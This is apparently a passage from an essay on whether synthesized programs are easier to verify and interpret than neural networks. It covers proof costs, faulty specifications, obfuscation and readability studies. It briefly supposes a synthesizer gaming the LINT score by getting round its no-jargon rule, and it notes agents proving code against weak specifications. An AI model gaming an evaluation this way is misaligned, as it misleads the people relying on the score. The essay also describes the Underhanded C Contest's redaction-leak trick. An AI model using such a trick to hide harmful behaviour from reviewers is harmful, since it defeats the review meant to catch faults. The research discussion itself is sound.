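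A ReLU network with only four units in each layer can, however, imitate any computer program if its output goes back in as its next input, as Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks*. The network stores the program's whole memory, a string of 0s and 1s, in the digits of a number. It writes the number in base 4 using only the digits 1 and 3, which leaves a gap between numbers that start with different digits. The gap lets the network read the first digit without a sudden jump, which ReLU units can't produce. Ordinary binary has no such gap because 0.0111... and 0.1 are the same number, just as 0.0999... equals 0.1 in decimal. One of the four units flags any input that contains other digits.

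Verification then gets harder as the network is allowed to run longer:

| What a tool has to verify | Can an algorithm always decide it? |
|---|---|
| Loop-free machine code with inputs of fixed size | Yes, but it may be very slow |
| A feed-forward ReLU network | Yes, NP-complete |
| A ReLU network that runs repeatedly, with the number of steps written as a tally | Yes, NP-complete |
| The same, with the number of steps written in ordinary digits | Yes, but provably too hard for any method that is always fast |
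| The same, with no limit on steps | No |
| A program with loops and unlimited memory | No |

The way of writing the limit matters because "1,000,000" is a short piece of text that asks for a million steps.

In theory, a synthesized program with loops belongs to a harder class than a fixed network. This is a worst-case result that assumes unlimited memory or, for the repeating network, numbers with unlimited precision. It is a poor guide to particular cases. The halving loop belongs to the undecidable class, yet a two-line proof shows that it finishes. A large feed-forward network belongs to a decidable class but may be too hard for any existing tool to analyze.

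Loop-free code can be just as hard to verify, though superoptimizers routinely prove that short pieces of it are equivalent. *We have proof automation now* (2026), a post on the ImperialViolet blog, describes a similar attempt for assembly code on a modern processor, using a tool from Amazon's cloud division. The method worked on tiny functions, but a supplied example that counts the 1s in a number needed more memory than the author's computer had. Neither the author nor several language models could get the method to scale.

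### What proofs cost and what they cover

The best-known proofs about real software took years. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that verifying it took about 20 person-years and over 100,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of C. According to ImperialViolet, which draws on the project's own retrospective, the engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C.

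CompCert is an optimizing C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The proof covers every program CompCert compiles, so nobody has to read the optimized output to know that it behaves as the source code specifies. However, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts a 2011 study that tested compilers with random programs. The study found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimization steps, but did find some in the unverified part that reads the source code.

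Language models have made proofs much easier to produce. Bursuc and colleagues report that within about a year, models went from verifying 68% of a set of existing Dafny programs to verifying 96%. Larger projects are harder. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) translated 43 multi-module software projects into Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. Coding agents had 90 minutes per project to write the functions and prove that they met all the specifications, 2,705 in total. The best agent, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 27 of the 43 projects. The second figure matters more to someone who needs the software, because the code may violate any specification that the agent couldn't prove.

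GPT-5.5's typical program had 65 lines of code and, by the end, 1,077 lines of proof. That is about 17 lines of proof for each line of code, in the same range as seL4, but machines wrote the proof in minutes. A small checker can confirm the proof, so nobody needs to read it.

The need for a proof can make code simpler. In five runs, agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a plainer, slower one that met the same specifications. They then proved all 250 specifications for those projects, compared with 201 when they had to use the original algorithm. The language models that proved properties of ImperialViolet's code also had to rewrite it in a plainer style first. Superoptimization has the opposite effect. However, five runs are few, and code that is easy to prove things about isn't always easy for people to understand.

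The most ambitious example comes from de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*. He is the chief architect of Lean, so he has an interest in its success. In an experiment at his organization, Claude translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean with little human help and proved this theorem:

```
decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
    for every compression level and all data under 1 GiB
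```

The proof has 32,000 lines, according to a conference summary by AI Engineer (2026). The theorem fits on two lines, and a programmer can understand it without knowing how compression works.

But the theorem would still be true if compress and decompress both returned their input unchanged, since it doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller or to follow the zlib format. (The experiment relied on zlib's existing tests for that.) It also doesn't cover damaged files or files that another program compressed. Nobody asked for the size limit, which came from the way Claude built its proof. A programmer told only that "decompressing returns the original data" wouldn't know about it. In slides from June 2026, Lean (2026) gives a newer version in which the caller sets the limit.

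In a test of how well the proofs worked, reported on kirancodes.me, a Claude agent attacked the code after its theorems and documentation had been removed. In about 19 hours, the agent ran the code on over 105 million generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the code written in Lean, which is remarkable for a compression library, but it did find two other bugs. The first was in the part that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. A 156-byte file that gave the size of its contents as several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The second was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which every Lean program depends. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, but for the largest possible n the sum overflowed 64 bits and came out as 23. The program could then write far past the end of the reserved space.

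Even the proof checker can be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted because of a bug in its kernel, the small core that checks proofs. The Lean team says it fixed the bug an hour after someone reported it, according to a statement skybrian quotes in the forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that another bug let Lean accept an absurdly short proof of the theorem. Both cases drew attention because the conclusions were so unlikely, but a false proof that a scheduling program meets its specification would look ordinary. Programmers have written several independent kernels for Lean, so users can check an important proof with more than one.

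### The specification has to be legible

The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes vericoding as leaving people only the specification to write. This works only as well as people can write and read specifications. For seL4, the simplest abstract specification has about 3,000 lines, compared with 10,000 lines of C. At 200 to 400 lines an hour, careful reading would take 7.5 to 15 hours for the specification and 25 to 50 for the C. That saving is useful but not dramatic, and formal logic is probably slower to read than C.

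Small slips can make a specification worthless. Suppose someone wants to require that a program answers yes for powers of two and no for all other numbers, but leaves out the brackets. In Lean, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and → means "if the left side is true, so is the right":

```
intended:          (power → yes) ∧ (¬power → no)
without brackets:   power → yes ∧ ¬power → no
how Lean groups it: power → ((yes ∧ ¬power) → no)
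```

Lean applies ∧ before →. If x is a power of two, the inner condition in the last line is false, because it requires that x not be a power of two. If x isn't a power of two, the outer condition is false. An implication with a false condition is true, so the last line is true either way. Every program therefore meets this specification, including one that always answers no.

This kind of mistake is common. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a collection of 161 programming problems with formal specifications written by people. The agents found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of them, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. Twelve of the faults were errors in the order of operations like the one above. Fifteen specifications had "and" where they needed "if". That mistake would turn "for every number x, if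 x is positive then the answer is right" into "every number x is positive and the answer is right", which no program can meet because zero isn't positive.

An impossible specification blocks the proof, which gives people a reason to look at it, but one that is too weak does not. The three agents in the audit proved programs correct against 34, 33 and 24 of the faulty specifications, and they succeeded more often when the fault made the specification weaker. Comparing each specification with a second one that an agent wrote independently from the same English description exposed most of the faults that the proofs missed. Ye, Lou and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to meet, which caught several errors in their own material. Such a proof can't show that a specification means what its author intended, so people reviewed each one.

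Plain-language versions of specifications help if they are accurate. An ImperialViolet post describes how language models proved, in about 20 minutes, a ten-line theorem about a table that a decompressor uses to turn bits into symbols. The post restates the theorem in four sentences, one of which is that the table has the correct size. Someone who doesn't read Lean has to trust this restatement, as users of LILO's library had to trust its descriptions. De Moura suggests that AI could explain specifications in plain language, but those explanations would need checking too.

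He also suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. For the power-of-two task, the specification would be that the & expression gives the same answer as the halving loop for every positive number. Readers then only need to understand the loop. This works when a simple program for the task exists, but it doesn't help with a voting system or a medical device, where, as de Moura points out, people first have to agree on what counts as correct.

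### Code that hides what it does

People also make programs hard to understand on purpose, which is called obfuscation. Companies use it to protect their methods or deter tampering. Ordinary tools replace names with meaningless ones and add roundabout steps, and the International Obfuscated C Code Contest has rewarded ingenious examples since 1984. These tricks slow readers down, but a patient reverse engineer can often undo them.

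Perfect obfuscation would scramble a program so that having its text is no more useful than being able to run it. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program. Their proof uses two programs whose text, however scrambled, reveals something that running them does not. Both contain the same secrets, a and b. The first returns b when its input is a, and zero otherwise. The second takes a program as its input and reports whether that program returns b when given a. Someone who has the text of both can feed the first to the second and get a yes, while someone who can only run them on chosen inputs has practically no chance of getting one.

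In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve a weaker kind of obfuscation, assuming that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard. If two programs have the same length and compute the same function, nobody can feasibly tell which one an obfuscated version came from. One could pad the halving loop and the & expression to the same length for 32-bit numbers and obfuscate both. A reader could still run either result but couldn't feasibly work out which method it started from. This limit on understanding applies even where Rice's theorem does not. Both programs finish on every positive 32-bit number, so running them on all of those would settle any question about what they compute there. Synthesized programs are unlikely to end up like this by accident, because the known constructions make programs enormously longer and slower, and searches favour short or fast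 ones.

Code that looks honest is probably the greater danger in practice. The Underhanded C Contest, which Scott Craver founded in 2005 and which last ran in 2015, asked for programs that do something harmful, pass a careful inspection, and look like an honest mistake if somebody finds the flaw. In 2008 the task was to black out a rectangle in an image while secretly letting some of the hidden content leak. The winning program worked on a format that stores each pixel's brightness as a number written in ordinary digits, from 0 for black to 255 for white. It replaced every digit in the rectangle with a zero:

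```
before:   255   255    0   255    0
after:    000   000    0   000    0
```

An image viewer reads 000 and 0 as the same number, so the rectangle looks completely black. But the number of digits still shows which pixels were white and which were black, and that is enough to recover black text on a white page.

De Moura argues that formal specifications are the defence against hidden faults, since an attacker can design a fault that the tests won't trigger, while a proof covers every input. But a proof covers only the properties somebody thought to specify. "Every pixel in the rectangle has the value zero" seems a sensible specification for this task, and the winning program meets it. The program fails a specification that rules out the leak, which requires any two images that differ only inside the rectangle to produce identical files.

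## Is a large synthesized program easier to interpret than a neural network that does the same job?

Chollet's comparison of agent-written code with a trained neural network is about code that nobody reads. Most people would expect the code to be easier to read than the network, for good reasons.

A program's parts usually have names, and a programmer can pause it after any line and look at the values. A rule often sits in one place, so a programmer who wants a shop's software to stop multiplying yen prices by 100 can search for the multiplication and edit it. Suppose the shop had instead trained a network with several thousand weights to turn prices into the amounts the bank expects. The factor of 100 would probably come from many weights acting together, and the usual way to change it would be to train the network again on new examples. A programmer can step through a network too, because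 it only multiplies, adds and applies simple functions, but the intermediate values have no names and usually no obvious meaning.

These advantages are plain in small programs. People disagree about whether they would survive in a program big enough to replace a large network.

### Taking the labels off

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that labels do much of the work when a model looks clear. His example is a causal model of a slippery pavement, in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Here it is with its labels and with random strings in their place:

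```
season -> sprinkler -> wet -> slippery        q7 -> b2 -> m1 -> t9
season -> rain      -> wet                    q7 -> k5 -> m1
```

The computer's calculations don't use the labels, so changing the labels doesn't change the model. With other labels, it could describe how the season affects a bedroom's temperature and a person's exercise, which in turn affect sleep and the next day's work.

Researchers who interpret neural networks try to find out what a unit corresponds to in the world, such as trees. Wentworth thinks that anyone who wants to understand the causal model must likewise ignore the labels and work out what q7 stands for. Calling a variable "tree" doesn't show that it tracks trees. He even suggests we are lucky that the units in networks come without names, since nobody can mistake a name for knowledge. LILO's false function names support him on this point.

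But his definition of interpretability covers only the connection between a model's parts and the world. Someone who reads the unlabelled version can still see that b2 and k5 affect t9 only through m1, and can predict that b2 will stop affecting t9 while m1 stays fixed. Reverse engineers work with unlabelled code every day, and they find out what it does, though slowly.

### Five parts or a trillion

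A commenter on Wentworth's post agreed with the argument but thought the title too strong because it ignores size. The commenter finds it plausible that a program usually needs far fewer unlabelled parts than a neural network for the same problem. A program with 5 parts is obviously easier to interpret than a network with 5,000. A program with a trillion parts may still be easier to interpret, in some literal sense, than a network with a quadrillion, but nobody could interpret either.

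In both cases, the network has a thousand times as many parts as the program. At one minute a part, a person would get through a five-part program in five minutes and a 5,000-part network in 83 hours, or about two weeks of work. A trillion-part network would take 1.9 million years, and the matching billion-part program would still take 1,900 years. So a fixed advantage for programs matters a great deal at small sizes and hardly at all at very large ones.

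In the same discussion, a researcher in probabilistic programming, in which models are programs that make random choices, defended program models by distinguishing clear names from clear structure. A system that learns programs for drawing handwritten characters or describing a series of measurements can use only building blocks that its designers chose. For measurements, these include a steady trend, a repeating cycle and a sudden change, so an analyst can check whether a learned program contains a cycle, whatever its variables are called. The researcher expected language models to supply the missing names. The researcher also cited the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software for creating images, and a simulator of epidemics as large symbolic models that are useful and far more interpretable than learned networks, even if no single person understands all of them.

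The other side replied that a program for drawing characters is a toy example. A learned model of the whole world, covering everything from the colour of tyres to which inequality to try on a maths problem, might be a billion times more complicated, and its structure might not stay clear. It is also hard to see how anyone could name a physicist's hunches in English.

I find the software examples weaker than they look, because people designed those systems and divided them into modules as they went. The examples show that a huge program can be legible when its authors had a theory of it, in Naur's sense, but they provide little evidence about a program of that size produced by a search. The point about building blocks is stronger, though a search that can use only trends, cycles and sudden changes will miss any pattern that isn't made of them. The grammars that restrict evolved scheduling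 rules have the same limitation.

### Does the task make the model hard to read?

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 post by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, takes the argument further. It attributes the opacity of language models to their subject matter, though people often blame the huge tables of numbers, or matrices, that training produces. A model that predicts text well has to represent whatever people write about, which is more or less everything. The post predicts that any other kind of model trained on the same text would also be very hard to interpret if it predicted as well as GPT-4.

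A task sets a minimum length for any program that performs it. A program that names the capital of every country, for example, needs about 200 entries in any programming language. But two programs for the same task can differ greatly in clarity, as the halving loop and x & (x-1) do. A list of 200 capitals is long but easy to check and correct, while a network may spread the same facts over millions of weights.

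Another participant in the discussion raised a further difficulty, specific to networks. They often represent more concepts than they have units by letting concepts share units, which is called superposition. One unit may then respond to several unrelated things, and a person can't tell from its activity which one caused it. A program that kept each concept in its own variable would not have this problem.

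Chess is a rare case in which both written rules and neural networks have done the same job. Programmers used to write legible rules by hand for judging positions, and these worked well until neural networks outperformed them. Further work might have improved the rules, but nobody can settle that now.

### Turning a network into a decision tree

It is possible to rewrite many neural networks as programs made only of conditions and formulas, with no loss of accuracy. As in the verification example, a ReLU network is just a weighted sum of its inputs once we know which units are on. The conversion turns each unit's on-or-off condition into a branch. Here is a network with two inputs and two units, followed by the equivalent tree:

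```
a = ReLU(x - y)
b = ReLU(x + y - 4)
output = a - 2*b + 1

if x - y > 0:
    if x + y - 4 > 0:   output = 9 - x - 3*y
    else:               output = x - y + 1
else:
    if x + y - 4 > 0:   output = 9 - 2*x - 2*y
    else:               output = 1
```

For x = 3 and y = 2, both units have the value 1, so the network outputs 1 - 2 + 1 = 0. The tree takes the first branch twice and gets 9 - 3 - 6 = 0.

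A unit in a later layer becomes a different condition in each branch, and these conditions can look unrelated. Suppose a third unit computes ReLU(a - b - 1). If a and b are both on, the third unit is on when y is below 1.5. If only a is on, the third unit is on when x - y is above 1. If a is off, the third unit is always off.

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feed-forward ReLU network has a decision tree that gives the same output for every input, as Aytekin had pointed out in 2022. The paper also treats each condition in the tree as a logical statement, which turns the network into a set of logical rules, the kind of model people usually call interpretable. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) gives a method for the conversion and describes it in the subtitle as a path to "ground truth explanations". The tree is faithful because it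 computes exactly what the network does, but it may still be hard to understand.

One obstacle to interpreting the program is its size. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that, in a type of network related to ReLU networks, M units can represent a decision tree with 2^M leaves, the end points that hold the answers. Twenty units are therefore enough for a tree with about a million leaves. The network stays small because it uses each unit in many branches, while the tree has to repeat the condition in each one.

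When a network has few inputs, many combinations of active and inactive units can never occur, which leaves fewer to examine. With two inputs, each first-layer unit corresponds to a line across a plane, and 300 lines divide the plane into at most 45,151 regions, each with one combination. With 300 or more inputs, all 2^300 combinations can occur, and even a photograph of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs.

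Following one input through the tree is manageable, since each unit adds at most one condition to the path. But every condition tests a weighted sum of all the inputs. While a doctor knows what the blood-pressure branch in Lipton's decision tree means, a weighted sum of 784 pixels has no such meaning, and neither does the formula at the end of the path.

The conversion also works in the other direction. *Editable XAI* (2026) turns a user-written decision tree into a network with the same structure. One layer represents the tree's conditions, and the next represents its branches. The network uses a smooth step in place of a strict yes or no, so its answers can differ slightly from the tree's near a boundary. A short, readable tree becomes a table of weights, though anyone who kept the original can still consult it.

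Being a program is not enough to make something legible. A decision tree converted from a large neural network has discrete steps, ordinary if-statements and exact behaviour, but a person would probably find it harder to understand than the network.

### Programs that people could edit

Researchers who synthesize programs to control robots or play games often cite legibility as a reason not to use a neural network. These programs are called programmatic policies, a policy being whatever chooses the next action. The best-known test of whether people can use one is in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021).

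The LEAPS system writes programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. The robot has five actions and can sense five things, such as whether the way ahead is clear. LEAPS first trains a network on 35,000 random programs to turn any program into a list of numbers and back, so that programs that behave similarly get similar lists. For each new task, it samples lists, turns them into programs, runs them, and moves its search towards the lists whose programs score best.

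The table compares average scores, where 1 is a perfect result, with those of a neural policy that sees the whole grid.

| Task | LEAPS program | Neural policy |
|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solve a maze | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add markers to existing ones | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Mark four corners | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Clean a house | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Harvest every marker | 0.45 | 0.90 |

On grids of 100 by 100 squares, the programs for stairs and mazes still scored 1.00 without any change, while the neural policies scored about zero. This is a strength of programs with loops, since "repeat until you reach the marker" works at any size. The harvesting program, however, scored zero on the large grid.

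Trivedi and colleagues then asked three people to improve the programs for the corners, the existing markers and the harvest. All three could program but did not know this language or its tasks. They had 30 minutes for each program and could change up to five statements, then tried again with a limit of three. Scores rose by an average of 97.1% with three edits and 125% with five. The corners task accounts for most of both averages because its score started at only 0.25. It rose to 0.75 with three edits and 0.92 with five, gains of 200% and 268%. Across the three tasks, the gain averaged 0.32 points with three edits and 0.41 with five.

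The printed examples make me doubt that this measured understanding of the synthesized code. In the program for the corners, the robot takes one step, turns right on the spot more than twenty times and puts down one marker. The participant who got a perfect score with three edits left all the turning in place and added a loop at the end:

```
repeat 4 times:
    repeat 9 times:
        move
    put down a marker
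    turn right
```

That is a complete solution to the task, and the person who wrote it needed to know almost nothing about the code above it except where that code left the robot. The interface also replayed the robot's movements and showed the score after each change, so people could keep trying until the score rose. A control group that started from an empty program with the same edit limit would have shown how much the synthesized code helped.

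Trivedi and colleagues write that people can't diagnose and improve neural policies by hand, but they didn't give anyone a neural policy to work on. People have edited some networks without retraining them. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* quotes researchers who found a pattern of activity linked to cheese in a network that moved a mouse through mazes. They used it to stop most of the cheese-seeking, with the simplest method they could think of and on the only network they had looked at. Removing a goal is a cruder change than adding a loop that visits four corners, but they also made it by hand.

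### Explaining a program so that another model can rebuild it

Because tests with people are expensive, *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) introduces LINT, a score that doesn't require them. One language model must explain a program in everyday words, without going through it line by line or using programming jargon, and another model checks the wording. A third model, which never sees the program, gets five attempts to write a new one from the explanation. The score measures how closely the best attempt matches the original program's behavior.

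The rule against jargon is necessary because an explanation could otherwise just restate the code. Bashir and colleagues point out that a model could describe a neural network by listing its weights, and that list would be enough to rebuild the network perfectly without anyone understanding it.

They first tried ten small C programs for tasks such as sorting and computing factorials, each in an ordinary version and in a version that had won the International Obfuscated C Code Contest. GPT-4 played all three roles. Every ordinary program scored 1 and every contest winner scored 0. The test is very easy, because any competent model can write a factorial program once the explanation makes clear that the program computes factorials. A score of 1 may therefore mean only that GPT-4 recognised a textbook exercise.

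The more informative test used programs that play MicroRTS, a small strategy game. Twenty came from a synthesizer and ten were written by people. The researchers added dead code to each program in two different amounts, which didn't change how it played. The table shows how often the original and rebuilt programs chose the same action, and how often they got the same result against ten opponents.

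| | No dead code | Some | More |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesized, same action | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| Synthesized, same result | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 |
| Written by people, same action | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Written by people, same result | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

For comparison, two different programs picked from the synthesized set chose the same action 73.3% of the time and had the same result 61.5% of the time. So adding 23 lines of dead code made GPT-4's explanation of a synthesized program about as useful as a description of a different program. This is a good reason to remove dead code from evolved programs before explaining them. The gap between synthesized and human programs is less informative, because they were in different languages and the researchers added different amounts of dead code.

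A high score doesn't guarantee a true explanation. In the example that Bashir and colleagues print, the program orders units to attack any enemy within range, but GPT-4 described these units as guarding the base while they "remain idle". The rebuilt program still contains the correct order, probably because both models had a description of the language that connects the two ideas. It behaved like the original and so got a perfect score, but a player who relied on the explanation would expect the units to do nothing.

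Bashir and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may know more about strategy games than a beginner, or less about an unusual language than its users. They say that nobody should train a synthesizer to raise the score, since it could learn to get round the rule against jargon, and that studies with people should remain the gold standard.

### Claims of clarity without readers

Two papers from 2026 suggest that the habit of assuming legibility has continued. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, synthesize programs that choose between standard rules for ordering jobs in a factory. They present this one as an example:

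```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
    most work remaining first
else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
    fewest operations remaining first
else:
    shortest task first
```

AM is the share of machines that are free, AO is the share of operations that could start, and the other three measure how evenly the work is spread. If all five are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235, so the program prioritizes jobs with the most work left. If the share of free machines rises to 0.8, the first sum drops to -0.017 and the second is 0.513, so the program switches to jobs with the fewest operations left. A reader can do this arithmetic but can't tell from the program why more free machines should reverse the priorities.

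Each condition is a weighted sum of all the inputs, like the branches of a tree converted from a network. The program is much easier to read than such a tree because it has two conditions and five named inputs. Hu and colleagues limit their programs to a depth of four, noting that "large programs are hard for humans to understand." With four conditions on every path, a program would have 15 conditions and 90 fitted numbers. A network with the same five inputs, two layers of 64 units and five outputs would have about 4,900 fitted numbers. At this scale, the commenter's comparison of five with 5,000 seems to apply.

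The program also did better than a neural network that chose between the same rules. On one set of benchmark problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, its schedules took 9.14% longer than the best known ones, compared with 16.96% for that network. A network that generates whole schedules did better than both, at 6.50%. The main paper's only test of clarity was having ChatGPT explain the example, which can't show whether a factory manager would understand it. EvoSpeak's explanations of similar rules contained plain errors.

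Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, learn chess tactics as logical rules and Karel strategies as programs. One rule in their notation describes a fork, a move after which one piece attacks two others at once. A chess player would recognise it immediately, but the researchers wrote that rule by hand from the chess literature. They note that researchers have studied methods for learning strategies much more than whether players understand the results, and they also leave that question to future work.

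Instead of a test, Krishnan and colleagues suggest measuring a model's size and the number of concepts a reader has to keep in mind. They cite a 2019 study by Isaac Lage and colleagues, who tested people on short sets of if-then rules and found that both measures were related to how well people performed. This supports the commenter's emphasis on counting parts, and it suggests counting invented functions as added complexity even when they make the program shorter. But the rule sets were small enough to read in one sitting, so we can't infer from the study how people would manage with thousands of rules.

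### Reading networks directly

Researchers have learned to read parts of neural networks. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* lists early successes, such as units that respond to Pokémon or to Catholicism and an edit that made a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Anthropic researchers later extracted large numbers of recognisable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2026, Gao and colleagues used a similar kind of internal direction to push a model towards clearer names in its code.

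These methods find individual concepts but fall far short of fully explaining how a network works. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the steps that led Claude 3.5 Haiku to particular answers. They reported that their methods gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

It may be easier to train a network to be readable from the start. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing almost all of their weights to be zero, so that each unit had few connections. They then removed everything a model didn't need for one narrow task. One task was to end quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. One unit detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later step copies that record to the end of the text, which is a procedure a programmer might write. On such tasks, the parts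 that remained were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But sparse models need far more computation than ordinary ones of the same ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Other researchers translate networks into code. In 2024, Eric Michaud and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, on 62 simple tasks such as adding binary numbers. Their system mapped each network's internal states to whole numbers and searched for formulas that connected one state to the next. It produced a working Python program for 32 of the tasks. Unlike the conversion to a tree, this method looks for a short program and can fail to find one. It works when the network has learned something simple, and people would expect a program synthesizer to do well in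 those cases too.

### What a fair comparison would need

A program that solves mazes is easier to interpret than a language model, but they do different jobs, so this doesn't show that programs are easier to interpret than networks in general. A fair experiment would compare a program and a network that do the same job equally well, including on unseen inputs. Such pairs are hard to find. On the harvest task, a person can read the LEAPS program, but it scores half of the neural policy's 0.90. A program that matched that score might be much longer, and the comparison should use the length of that program.

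A fair comparison would give the program and the network the same labels. If the program's inputs have names such as "front is clear", the network's inputs should have them too. A separate round could replace every name with a random string, as Wentworth suggests. The readers would need similar experience, equal time and the best tools for each form, such as a debugger for the program and software for finding and changing the network's features.

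The questions should test what legibility is for, such as predicting the next action in an unfamiliar situation, explaining a failure, and changing one behaviour without disturbing the rest. Some participants should get neither the program nor the network, to show how much people can do from knowing the task alone. The experiment would also have to use several sizes, because the disagreement is mainly about what happens as the number of parts grows.

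Trivedi and colleagues came closest to being able to compare programs with networks directly. One of their neural policies used the same five perceptions as the programs and had to solve the same tasks, so they could have asked people to interpret both. The tree conversions offer an even better match, since the network and the tree agree on every input, but the papers on them cover the mathematics, not readers. The explain-and-rebuild test would also work on a network, provided the explanation couldn't list the weights. Bashir and colleagues compared programs only with worse versions of the same programs.
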